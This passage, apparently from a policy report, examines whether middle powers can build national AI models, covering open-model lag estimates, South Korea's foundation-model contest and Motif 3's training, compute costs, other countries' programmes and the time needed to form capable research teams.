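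Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in finding a small gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used nine benchmarks, including two whose questions were not public.

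| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 3 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | The best at each point | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Several | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo (American) | 6 |
| Epoch AI, hacking skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (Chinese) | 8 |

The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune models for public tests, whose questions can also leak into training data. The private figure is probably closer to what a ministry would notice in its own work. Both figures understate the lag behind the frontier, because the analysis counts from the day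 a closed model went on sale, and companies use their models internally before that.

The measures also disagree about the trend. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. In Raschka's figures, R1 was 130 days behind at release, further than Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 (71 days), Kimi K3 (95) or Kimi K3.1 Pro (64). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had upset estimates of a six-to-twelve-month Chinese lag, partly because it beat Fable 5 in a test of building web pages. But a single release is weak evidence of a trend, because the lag is shortest on release day and grows until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days within a month.

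In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open-weight models can handle has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. Few people expect that, and the rates come from a short period in which developers of open models were still adopting reasoning. The safest reading of all these figures is that the lag has stayed between roughly three and ten months, with no clear trend.

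To beat the models it can already download, a country would have to train one that is within about three months of the frontier, or about six months if it rules out Chinese models. A laboratory that needs eleven months to train each model on 1,000 chips is unlikely to do this, except in areas other developers neglect, such as the national language.

### Whether followers can keep up

Followers have kept pace with much less computing than the leaders. Epoch AI's essay estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and considers three ways they might make up the difference. They could invent better methods, but the leaders have more chips for testing ideas and can pay researchers more. They could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can also copy theirs, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would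 still need perhaps three months for a training run. The third way, distillation, helps followers most, and the essay's guess is that it makes up for a several-fold difference in computing, though probably not a tenfold one.

If this is right, the lag has stayed steady because the ratio of computing power has also stayed steady. The essay says Chinese companies are unlikely to narrow the gap much over the next two or three years, and that it could widen in the near term as American data centres open and export controls hold China back. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between Chinese and American AI may already be widening. A middle power would start with fewer chips than these companies and face the same problem.

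The leaders may also pull ahead by using their own AI for research. Coding agents can write training software, run experiments and look for faults, and a company with ten times as many chips can run many more agents. It can also use its newest model before anyone else has it. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay described the effect as noticeable at most, but predicted that it would become much larger within a few years. The leaders could then extend their lead even if followers kept the same share of the world's chips.

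A lag measured in months could hide a growing gap in capability. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index, or about two points a month. If agents doubled the leaders' pace and followers still reached each level four months later, the gap would grow to 16 points. Followers can rent the same agents once they are on sale, which would especially help small teams, since they have fewer engineers to write and debug software. How far followers fall behind depends on how long the leaders keep their best agents to themselves and whether foreigners can rent them at all.

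## What national programmes have built so far

South Korea is the best test of a national programme so far. Several companies there have trained large models from scratch with government chips, and the government has published how the models scored against each other.

### Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched its national AI foundation model project as a competition in June 2025. It picked five teams, each led by a company, lent them chips and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

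In January 2026 the ministry eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then held an extra selection and admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

Naver was eliminated after a dispute over what "from scratch" means. Its model accepted text and images, and its vision encoder, the component that processes images, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. In *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, 이 (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, cites the case as a sign that the first stage tested whether companies could build models themselves.

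Nobody can withdraw an encoder a company has already downloaded, so the objection makes more sense as a rule about skill. A team that borrows a component has not learned to train it and cannot be sure what the original developer put in. But a team can depend heavily on others without using their weights. Motif trained its language model from random weights, yet about 70% of its training text came from collections Nvidia had published.

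### The August results

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results on agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability into an Intelligence Index. In August 2026 the ministry announced that Motif 3 had scored 47, which put it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31, but the ministry kept LG and eliminated Motif.

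The ministry first published only averages and gaps. It released the full scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*).

| Team | Model | Benchmarks (out of 40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
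| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The Artificial Analysis index counted for only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and tests by a Korean government agency made up the rest. Motif scored 47 on the index and received 11.9 points for it. At the same rate, LG's 31 would be worth about 7.8 points, so Motif's 16-point lead on the index gave it a lead of only about four points in the contest.

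Motif lost more points than that in the user ratings. If users had rated Motif 3 as highly as K-EXAONE 2.0, its total would have been 70.6, level with SK Telecom in first place. The published scores therefore suggest that user ratings decided the outcome, although the ministry's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that no single category had.

The user score came from 49 experienced AI users and 185 members of the public, who knew which company had made each model. Motif and some other teams complained that people might favour a familiar name. Nobody has established how much this affected the scores, according to *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (김, 2026). The government replied that users could work out which model they were testing by asking it questions. But by early November, it was discussing with the teams whether to hide company and model names in the third evaluation.

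Even a blind test would not measure the model alone. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean software company, pointed out that users also react to the interface and to the tools connected to the model (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). Other experts in the article's survey on how to improve the contest wanted the ministry to measure usability by response time, running costs and results in real workplaces. A start-up with a strong model and a rough interface would do badly in the August test but could catch up quickly.

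There is still a good case for judging models by more than benchmarks. 이 argues that developers who focus on one index will tune their models to it, and that this index is mostly in English and does not test Korean law or administration. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about claims that teams had tuned their models this way, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. But a high score does not show that a model will work reliably when thousands of people use it at once, or that a company can connect it to its own databases at a reasonable cost.

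Of the three surviving teams, SK Telecom had large commercial services, Upstage was working with the web portal Daum and the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, and LG had experience in manufacturing and chemicals. These advantages don't show that people choose the teams' models over alternatives. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that many Korean workplaces were still using Chinese open-weight models (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). He said the project's next goal should be models that people choose for their work, rather than a few more benchmark points.

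### How far a thousand chips go

The ministry promised each team about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first half. Bae told parliament in October that the 1,000 chips were per team, according to 서 (2026) in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, though some reports leave it unclear whether the teams had to share them.

The cost also suggests that each team gets its own 1,000 chips. A ministry official put six months' rental at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, and 120 billion won for all three, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. One thousand chips running for six months provide about 4.4 million chip-hours, so the price is about $6.80 per chip-hour, not far above the $5.50 implied by Carnegie's data-centre figures. If the three teams shared 1,000 chips, the price would be about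 $20 per chip-hour, which is implausible.

Six months with 1,000 chips is barely enough to pre-train one model on the scale of Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, leaving almost nothing for experiments or reinforcement learning. Teams therefore have to train something smaller or bring chips of their own. Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters, of which it uses 13.2 billion for each token, and Motif pre-trained it on about 12.5 trillion tokens:

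```
6 × 13.2 billion × 12.5 trillion ≈ 1 × 10²⁴ operations
```

That is about a seventh of the computing behind MAI-Base-1 and less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. If Motif's chips ran as fast as Microsoft's did, the job would take about 550,000 chip-hours, or a month on 768 chips. It would cost $3 million to $4 million at the prices above. The true figure could be higher, since smaller teams often use their chips less efficiently. The estimate also leaves out experiments and post-training.

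Two of Motif's competitors concentrated on building larger models. SK Telecom went from 519 billion parameters in its first model to 688 billion in A.X K2, and LG made K-EXAONE more than three times larger. *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"* (박, 2026) quotes an LG research head who admits that the gains may look modest but calls the step necessary for competing with the largest models. LG may be right in the long run, since larger models have more room to improve, but on the August index Motif beat both companies with a model less than half the size of A.X K2.

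### How Motif trained its model

Motif is a small company. Its first report, *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), lists 25 contributors. By December 2025 the company had also published *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (Lee and Lim, 2025), a guide to reinforcement learning on a 12.7-billion-parameter model. Its latest model is described in *Motif 3* (2026).

Motif had trouble keeping its model's experts balanced during pre-training. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that receives more text early on learns faster, so the router sends it still more, while other experts learn almost nothing. Motif added random noise to the router's choices at the start so that more experts received text, but the balance still collapsed occasionally in the earliest layers. When this happened, the engineers replaced the affected layer's router with a copy of the one from a neighbouring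 layer that was still balanced. They saw no further collapses after these repairs.

Motif also published the warning signs it watches. For example, an expert is probably starved if it is the least used and receives less than 30% as many tokens as a typical one, while a figure above 70% is healthy. Teams once had to learn this kind of rule in person from an experienced engineer.

After supervised fine-tuning, Motif trained seven specialists, six of them by reinforcement learning:

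| Specialist | Practice tasks | How Motif scored the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Command-line tasks with up to 100 turns and one hour | A program checks the outcome |
| Office work | Spreadsheets, slides and reports | A language model compares each document with a reference, in both orders |
| Long documents | Hard questions, some of which the model should decline | 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining, 0 for a wrong one |
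| Mathematics | Competition and research problems | Checking software, or a language model for proofs |
| Code and science | Programs and scientific calculations | Tests, or a language model where tests cannot decide |
| Conversation | Instructions, safety and many Korean requests | Written criteria, applied by a language model for the Korean tasks |
| Software engineering | Changes to real projects | No reinforcement learning; fine-tuning on solutions that passed the tests |

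The scoring for long documents favours admitting ignorance over making an unlikely guess. If we leave aside partial answers, a model raises its expected score by answering only when it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

Motif used GRPO with most of ByteDance's changes from *DAPO*, including the same upper clip of 0.28. It compared each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, each correct answer is 0.86 above the average of the other seven and each wrong one is 0.29 below. Before training, the model attempted each problem four to eight times, and Motif removed problems it never solved or solved too reliably.

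Motif used NeMo RL, Nvidia's open-source library, instead of writing its own reinforcement-learning system. It connected its own training code to the library without changing Nvidia's code. Rewriting the model for the library's built-in software would have created a second version that might have behaved differently from the pre-trained one. Motif got its practice environments and checkers through NeMo Gym, another free Nvidia library. Environments are therefore less of an obstacle than *Against Comparative Advantage* suggests, at least for common kinds of task.

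Motif discarded rollouts that were more than one update old, whereas Microsoft accepts them up to 40 updates old. If not enough fresh rollouts had arrived, Motif made the trainer wait. This wastes some chip time but avoids one cause of instability. Motif also limited the correction for differences between the generator's and trainer's probabilities to between 0.2 and 5, and froze the router's weights throughout.

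Finally, it merged all seven specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, the method that *DeepSeek-V4* describes. A small Korean company was therefore using a very similar structure to DeepSeek's in the same year, 2026.

Motif 3 comes closest to the tests that would settle whether published knowledge is enough. A small team from a middle power pre-trained a large mixture-of-experts model and applied GRPO to it with a public library. The resulting model outscored every other model from outside the US and China on an independent index. The evidence is imperfect because, before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on reasoning examples, many of them from Nvidia's collections, and the team already had experience from training several smaller models.

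The result falls short of the "full-stack" independence that Korea's lead AI strategist has called for, according to Chatham House. Motif depended on Nvidia for chips, most of its training text and much of its software. Only the chip supply could be cut off in future, because Motif has already downloaded the text and software.

Motif designed its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which would have been difficult if it had adapted a foreign model. The tokenizer treats common Korean phrases as single units. In Motif's test on Korean Wikipedia, it needed about 24% fewer tokens than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 for the same text and 37% fewer than DeepSeek-V4. Using fewer tokens makes Korean answers cheaper to produce, regardless of how the model ranks on an English index.

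### A new aim and a much larger budget

The government no longer considers 95% of the leaders' performance a realistic target for the contest. Ryu says ministry officials and companies both concluded that competition had entered a different phase after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. Bae now says the aim is to get close to the open models that people use around the world, and wants the contest's models to spread through industry and public services.

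The more ambitious goal has moved to a separate frontier programme, due to start in March 2027, for which the government has set aside 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per chip, roughly three times what Leicht allowed for each Blackwell chip including its data centre. It presumably also covers servers, networking and other costs.

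Unlike the contest, the frontier programme will pool resources. Ryu says the companies told the ministry they could not reach the frontier if it only gave each of them more chips. The state will buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the public can receive part of any profit, and private investors must match its investment. The ministry plans to invite applications as soon as parliament passes the budget and to choose who gets the investment around February, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

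Under the definitions of the three targets, this is a fast-follower plan. On 2 October, Ryu told reporters that competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic and proposed getting close to the best Chinese open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). The newspaper ETNews describes a more ambitious goal, overtaking the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba (박, 2026, *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*). A model that only came close to the Chinese ones would appeal mainly to buyers who distrust Chinese models or need better Korean.

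Even so, money should not be the main obstacle to following the leading developers. Korea's chip budget alone is more than ten times what MiniMax or Z.ai spent on research computing in a year, although the strongest Chinese developers may spend more than those two. Korea would also have more and newer chips than Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Base-1. It would still have far too few to match the American leaders, whose computing budgets are many times larger.

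Critics doubt that Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's winners with few customers. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University fears that the state will pay twice for the same data. He wants it to state its goals and deadlines, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Both spoke to Lee (2026) for *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

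Bae answers that the contest spreads AI through the economy, while the frontier programme addresses cybersecurity and scientific problems that existing models cannot solve. This division is reasonable if the contest's models are cheaper to run or suited to particular industries. But a developer can distil a small, cheap model from a large one, so a successful frontier programme could supply both kinds of model.

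The opposition objects to how the government is spending the money. Park Jeong-ha, a member of parliament, put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that one company could monopolise the benefits. Bae said the ministry had first planned to give the work to the contest's two winners, but changed its mind because moving from 1,000 chips to 10,000 or more would look like favouritism. By late October the ministry had not decided whether to set up a special company.

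The contestants, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the government expects to choose two winners in mid-February. Each winner can keep the 1,000 chips the ministry promised for 2027 or try to join the frontier programme, where a place is not guaranteed. The columnist 유 (2026) asks in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* what companies are supposed to gain from taking part.

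President Lee Jae Myung confirmed the plan in a budget speech in early November. Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, reports that the 4.7 trillion won comes on top of about $16 billion for AI, chips and data centres in 2027. Korea is therefore increasing its investment in a national model, even though the first year missed its original target.

### How other countries compare

Teams in India and the United Arab Emirates each trained a foreign model to reason before building reasoning models on their own base models. The Indian start-up Sarvam built Sarvam-M in 2025 by fine-tuning Mistral Small and then applying RLVR. In 2026 it released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch on chips from the government's IndiaAI Mission.

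In Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned the Alibaba model on another model's reasoning traces before applying reinforcement learning. Researchers at ETH Zurich criticised the published scores, partly because some test problems also appeared in the training data. The university has since pre-trained its own 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2, and built a second version of K2 Think on it.

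In both countries, developers could practise post-training on a model built by others while they prepared to pre-train their own. This is cheaper than learning everything at once, and they still have a working model if their own pre-training fails.

The Emirates' earlier Falcon models show that training with a lot of computing does not keep a model competitive for long. In 2023 the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The model uses all 180 billion parameters for every token, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times as many as Motif 3. Falcon 180B was among the strongest open models of its time, but later Falcon releases were much smaller, and newer designs get far better results from less computing.

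Apertus, the Swiss model, was designed so that anyone could inspect its data and code. Its developers also took more care than most over copyright and coverage of small languages. They did not use RLVR in the original release, which helps explain its near-zero score on competition mathematics. That score does not measure what Switzerland was trying to achieve, but it would matter to a ministry that wants help with difficult analysis.

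Mistral is the only company discussed here that has both published a full account of its reasoning training and kept replacing its large models. It trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips in 2025 and released Large 4 in October 2026. Mistral is a private company with customers, not a government programme, so its record is better evidence of what French engineers and investors can do than of what a ministry can do.

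Cohere, a Canadian company, also trains its own models, including the 111-billion-parameter Command A. It has combined with Aleph Alpha, a German company that had largely stopped competing on general models to focus on software for businesses and governments. The combination gives Cohere a way into the German public sector but leaves one fewer European company training its own large models.

Japan's Noetra is still mostly at the planning stage. Its planned cluster would have far more computing power than the other projects in the table used, but we can't tell from the number of chips how well the team will use them.

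The table compares these projects. Developers supplied most of the chip numbers, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Project | Starting point | Reasoning training | Chips | Cost or staff | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3, South Korea | From scratch | Own reinforcement learning, then merged specialists | About 768 B200s from the state | Estimated $3–4 million for pre-training; 25 contributors to the first model | 47 on the Artificial Analysis index |
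| K-EXAONE 2.0, South Korea | From scratch | – | About 768 B200s from the state | – | 31 on the same index |
| Mistral, France | From scratch | Own reinforcement learning; some smaller models also distilled | 3,000 H200s for Large 3 | – | – |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | From scratch | No RLVR in the first release | 4,096 GH200s | $9–18 million at rental prices | 0.1% on AIME 2025, measured by the Olmo team |
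| Sarvam 105B, India | From scratch, after adapting Mistral Small | Own reinforcement learning | H100s from the state | – | – |
| K2 Think, UAE | Qwen2.5-32B; second version on its own base | Distilled, then own reinforcement learning | – | – | ETH Zurich disputed the published scores |
| Falcon 180B, UAE | From scratch | None; it predates the method | Up to 4,096 A100s | – | – |
| Command A, Canada | From scratch | Own reinforcement learning | – | – | – |
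| Noetra, Japan | Planned | – | About 27,500 planned | – | – |

The gaps limit conclusions about value for money. Apertus's cost covers only chip time for training, Motif's is an estimate for one stage, and neither includes salaries. An index score of 47 and an AIME score of 0.1% also measure different things, and developers' own results are hard to compare because each developer chooses its tests and settings.

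The sample also over-represents successful projects. Companies publish reports on the models they release, while teams that abandon a run usually say nothing, so nobody can calculate how often national projects fail. Korea is a partial exception because the losers of its contest are publicly known, but even they had working models, and one of those models was the best in the contest by an international measure.

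### Results for each target

Adapting an open-weight model works reliably. Singapore, India and the Emirates have all done it with modest teams and far fewer chips than pre-training requires. There is weaker evidence that the adapted models are still worth having a year later, when a newer foreign model may handle the local language just as well without extra training.

Middle powers can also train a national model from scratch, and no longer only through their largest companies. At least five of the countries in the table have done so, and Motif 3 ranked among the models of the world's top ten developers on an outside test. Demand for these national models remains unproven. Korea's government is eager to promote the four models from the second stage of its contest, but its own minister says that many workplaces use Chinese ones.

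Staying close to the frontier takes repeated success, and there is little evidence of that so far. Mistral has released one large model after another, but Falcon did not continue at the size it reached in 2023. Motif has had one strong result and lost its place in the government's chip programme immediately after. An Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, said that what happens to eliminated teams over the following six months will show whether Korea really wants to build an industry or only to pick winners.

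No middle power has reached the frontier. This is only weak evidence against Leicht's coalition, because none has tried with anything close to $500 billion. Korea's new programme, the most expensive in this comparison, would cost less than 3% of that even if private investors supplied all 11 trillion won. The official in charge of explaining the programme does not expect it to match the Americans.

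## How long it takes to form a capable team

South Korea's frontier programme has money for 10,000 chips and for training data, but it also needs people who know how to use them. A country can train new researchers, hire experienced ones from leading laboratories, or let its engineers learn by building one model after another. Successful teams have usually combined these approaches, so any estimate of how long each takes on its own is partly guesswork.

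The core of a team can be small. *Magistral* lists 99 people, only 19 of them as core contributors. The Olmo 3 report has 30 core contributors, and Motif's first report names 25 people in total. These counts are rough, because companies choose whom to credit, and a paper about reasoning may leave out people who built the base model or ran the cluster. Based on these counts, a national model seems to need two or three dozen people who know the work well, and perhaps a hundred more to support them.

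### How long four teams took

The table counts the months from a team's start to the first reasoning model it trained on a base model of its own.

| Team | Start | Reasoning model | Months | People | Leaders' earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, China | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 | 31 who appear on all seven main papers | Founder ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund |
| Mistral, France | April 2023 | Magistral, June 2025 | 26 | 99, including 19 core contributors | Google DeepMind and Meta |
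| Microsoft AI, US | March 2024 | MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | 27 | – | Head co-founded DeepMind and Inflection AI |
| Motif, South Korea | First model report, 2025 | Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning, December 2025 | Under 12 | 25 on the first report | – |

Mistral's first employee joined on 5 June 2023, according to Mistral AI, and the company released its first model on 27 September, less than four months later. The founders already knew the work, so much of the time needed to form this team had passed before the company existed. IBM's *What is Mistral AI?* notes that Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, where he was a lead author of an influential paper on how performance depends on a model's size and training data. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. Meta's first Llama paper has 14 authors, and four of them, including Lample and Lacroix, are also listed on *Magistral*.

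Adding reasoning also took less than the full 26 months. For most of that period nobody had published a recipe, and Mistral released Magistral less than five months after R1. A team that can already train good ordinary models can apparently add reasoning in about half a year.

The other teams had advantages that the table leaves out. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had never worked at a leading AI laboratory, but his hedge fund already employed AI researchers and owned a large cluster. Microsoft AI is part of a company that has done research for decades, though MAI-Thinking-1 was Microsoft's first reasoning model not distilled or fine-tuned from another developer's model, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*. Motif's count starts with a published report, so it excludes earlier preparation.

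All four teams succeeded, and most had experienced leaders. The sample doesn't include teams that gave up or are still trying after five years. A country starting now should therefore treat 18 to 27 months as a good result.

### Training new researchers

A doctorate takes three to five years in most countries. A government would first need about a year to find supervisors and students. Few universities can afford large training runs, so graduates would then need another year or two of experience with them. Training a useful engineer this way would take five to eight years from the government's decision to start.

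Abu Dhabi's experience fits this estimate. The emirate established the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019. By 2025, according to AI World, the university stood out at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, among institutions outside China and the United States. That year it released K2 Think, which was built on a base model from Alibaba, and only later did it build a reasoning model on its own base model. This took six or seven years from the university's founding, even though it recruited established professors from abroad.

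Not everybody on the team needs a doctorate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people outside China from their papers, datasets and models. Among these people, about 43% in South Korea, 37% in Canada and 26% in Germany have a doctorate. A country could therefore train many of its engineers in perhaps three years, through a master's degree and work experience, but it would still need somebody to teach them how to run a large cluster.

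### Whether the graduates stay

South Korea lost more AI workers than it gained in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, according to a central bank study described in The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025). About 11,000 Korean AI professionals worked abroad by 2024. The Asia Business Daily reports that 57,000 worked in Korea, where AI skills raised pay by only about 6%. The bank's economists used online profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, of 1.1 million people who had worked in Korea, so the study misses people without a profile and relies on self-reported skills.

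Other Korean figures show a similar pattern, though they cover all of science and engineering. In a central bank survey of more than 2,700 specialists, 42.9% of those working in Korea were considering a job abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily. Asia News Network's *Nearly 1 in 5 Korean science Ph.D.s plan to leave Korea* reports that most of the new doctorate holders who plan to go want a temporary research post. Some of them will return with more experience. Permanent departures of senior people do more damage because the country also loses teachers. Stanford FSI's *Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future* reports that 56 professors left Seoul National University for foreign institutions in four years.

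For other countries, the answer depends on which people researchers count. The table compares two measures from the *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly flows are the report's 12-month averages multiplied by 12, which assumes the averages are monthly figures.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 (Zeki) | Net arrivals in a year (Zeki) | Net arrivals per 10,000 LinkedIn members |
|---|---|---|---|
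| United States | 220,520 | +312 | +1.22 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 | +1.04 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +31 | +4.40 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 | – |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 | +0.17 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | +1.23 |

Canada and Germany lose people by one measure and gain them by the other. The measures could both be right because they cover different groups. The last column, from Stanford HAI, covers LinkedIn members with AI skills, including many who use AI in ordinary software jobs. Zeki counts a narrower group of people who have published something. Canada may therefore be attracting AI workers while losing researchers. The definition also greatly affects the totals. In South Korea, Zeki counts about 6,000 people and the central bank counts 57,000.

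The losses in the Zeki data are also small. Canada's loss of 85 people is less than 0.3% of its total. But the loss would be serious if those 85 included most of the Canadians who had ever trained a large model, and we can't tell from either dataset whether they did.

Recent migration trends favour countries that want to keep their researchers. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell 89% between 2017 and 2025, with an 80% fall in the last year alone. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found that 19% fewer people with doctorates in any field were moving between countries, and that English-speaking destinations were losing ground to continental Europe. The drawback for governments that hope to recruit from American laboratories later is that researchers who never join one cannot bring its methods home.

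### Hiring from leading laboratories

Hiring experienced people is much faster than training new ones. A project with money could probably make its first such hires within six to twelve months, allowing for negotiations, notice periods and visas. Collins found that personal contact passed on knowledge about lasers that papers could not, which is a reason to expect a few experienced people to help a lot.

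Leicht's plan for a $500 billion coalition relies on this route. He wants most of the engineers to be former employees of leading laboratories, and calls their recruitment a "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Researchers in America often change employers and take working methods with them, so no technique stays secret for long. A new laboratory that hired enough of them could start with unpublished methods. The need for such hiring has grown because developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI.

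His staffing plan has three levels:

| Group | Number | Cost over four years (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | About 7 | 2.5 |
| Senior researchers | About 150 | 10 |
| Other staff | About 3,000 | 40 |
| Compensation for company shares that recruits give up | – | At least 10 |

Leicht rounds the total to $65 billion. The founders would receive hundreds of millions of dollars each, because such people already own valuable shares in American companies. The other staff would cost about $3.3 million a year each, because the project could not offer them shares that might rise sharply in value. His figure for senior researchers looks too high. He puts their pay at $5 million to $8 million a year, and even at $8 million, 150 people would cost under $5 billion over four years. Correcting this would not change the total's order of magnitude, and Leicht says his numbers are reliable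 only to that level.

The project would first approach respected research leaders, ideally citizens of the member countries working in America. These leaders would then recruit others, because researchers judge a new laboratory largely by who leads it. Leicht expects the project to produce a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. He hopes for a frontier model after two years.

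Leicht's plan would require recruiting the equivalent of most of a leading laboratory's staff, which he puts in the mid-thousands. Most of the recruits would have to come from competing laboratories that also need them. A national model below the frontier needs far fewer people. Ten or twenty experienced hires could make up half the core of a team like Mistral's.

### How willing researchers are to move

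The best evidence on whether researchers return home concerns Chinese researchers in America. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, runs the Global AI Talent Tracker, which samples researchers who published at NeurIPS and records where they studied and work. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* treats these researchers as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of the 675 people in the 2019 sample, exactly 100 had taken their first degree in China and worked at American institutions.

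Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) checked where those 100 were six years later in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The 87 had stayed through visa delays, a pandemic and investigations of Chinese scientists, even as China's own AI companies became much more attractive. A middle power with weaker companies should not expect a larger share of its researchers to return unless it offers a lot of money or an unusually appealing project.

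But a few returnees can be enough. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the developer of the leading open-weight model. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu more recently left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent.

The sample covers only people who published at one academic conference in 2019, before ChatGPT, and 40 of the 87 who stayed are professors. The engineers who keep a 10,000-chip training run going may never have submitted a paper to that conference.

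### Why the hiring route may close

Leicht warns that people recruited from leading AI companies may soon know less of what a new laboratory needs. These companies increasingly divide their work so that each employee sees only part of it. AI agents are also taking over work that used to require people to share information, so fewer employees learn how the whole system works. A senior researcher who leaves could then bring little of the company's method to a new laboratory.

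He offers no measurements of this, and an outsider would probably struggle to get any. The mechanism is plausible, and it matters most at the frontier, where a project needs this year's methods. Someone who left a leading laboratory in 2025 can still teach a national team how to balance the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, diagnose a failing training run or organise a cluster. DeepSeek replaced much of its R1 recipe within a year and a half, so specific techniques go out of date quickly, but judgement about what to check first should last longer.

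### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

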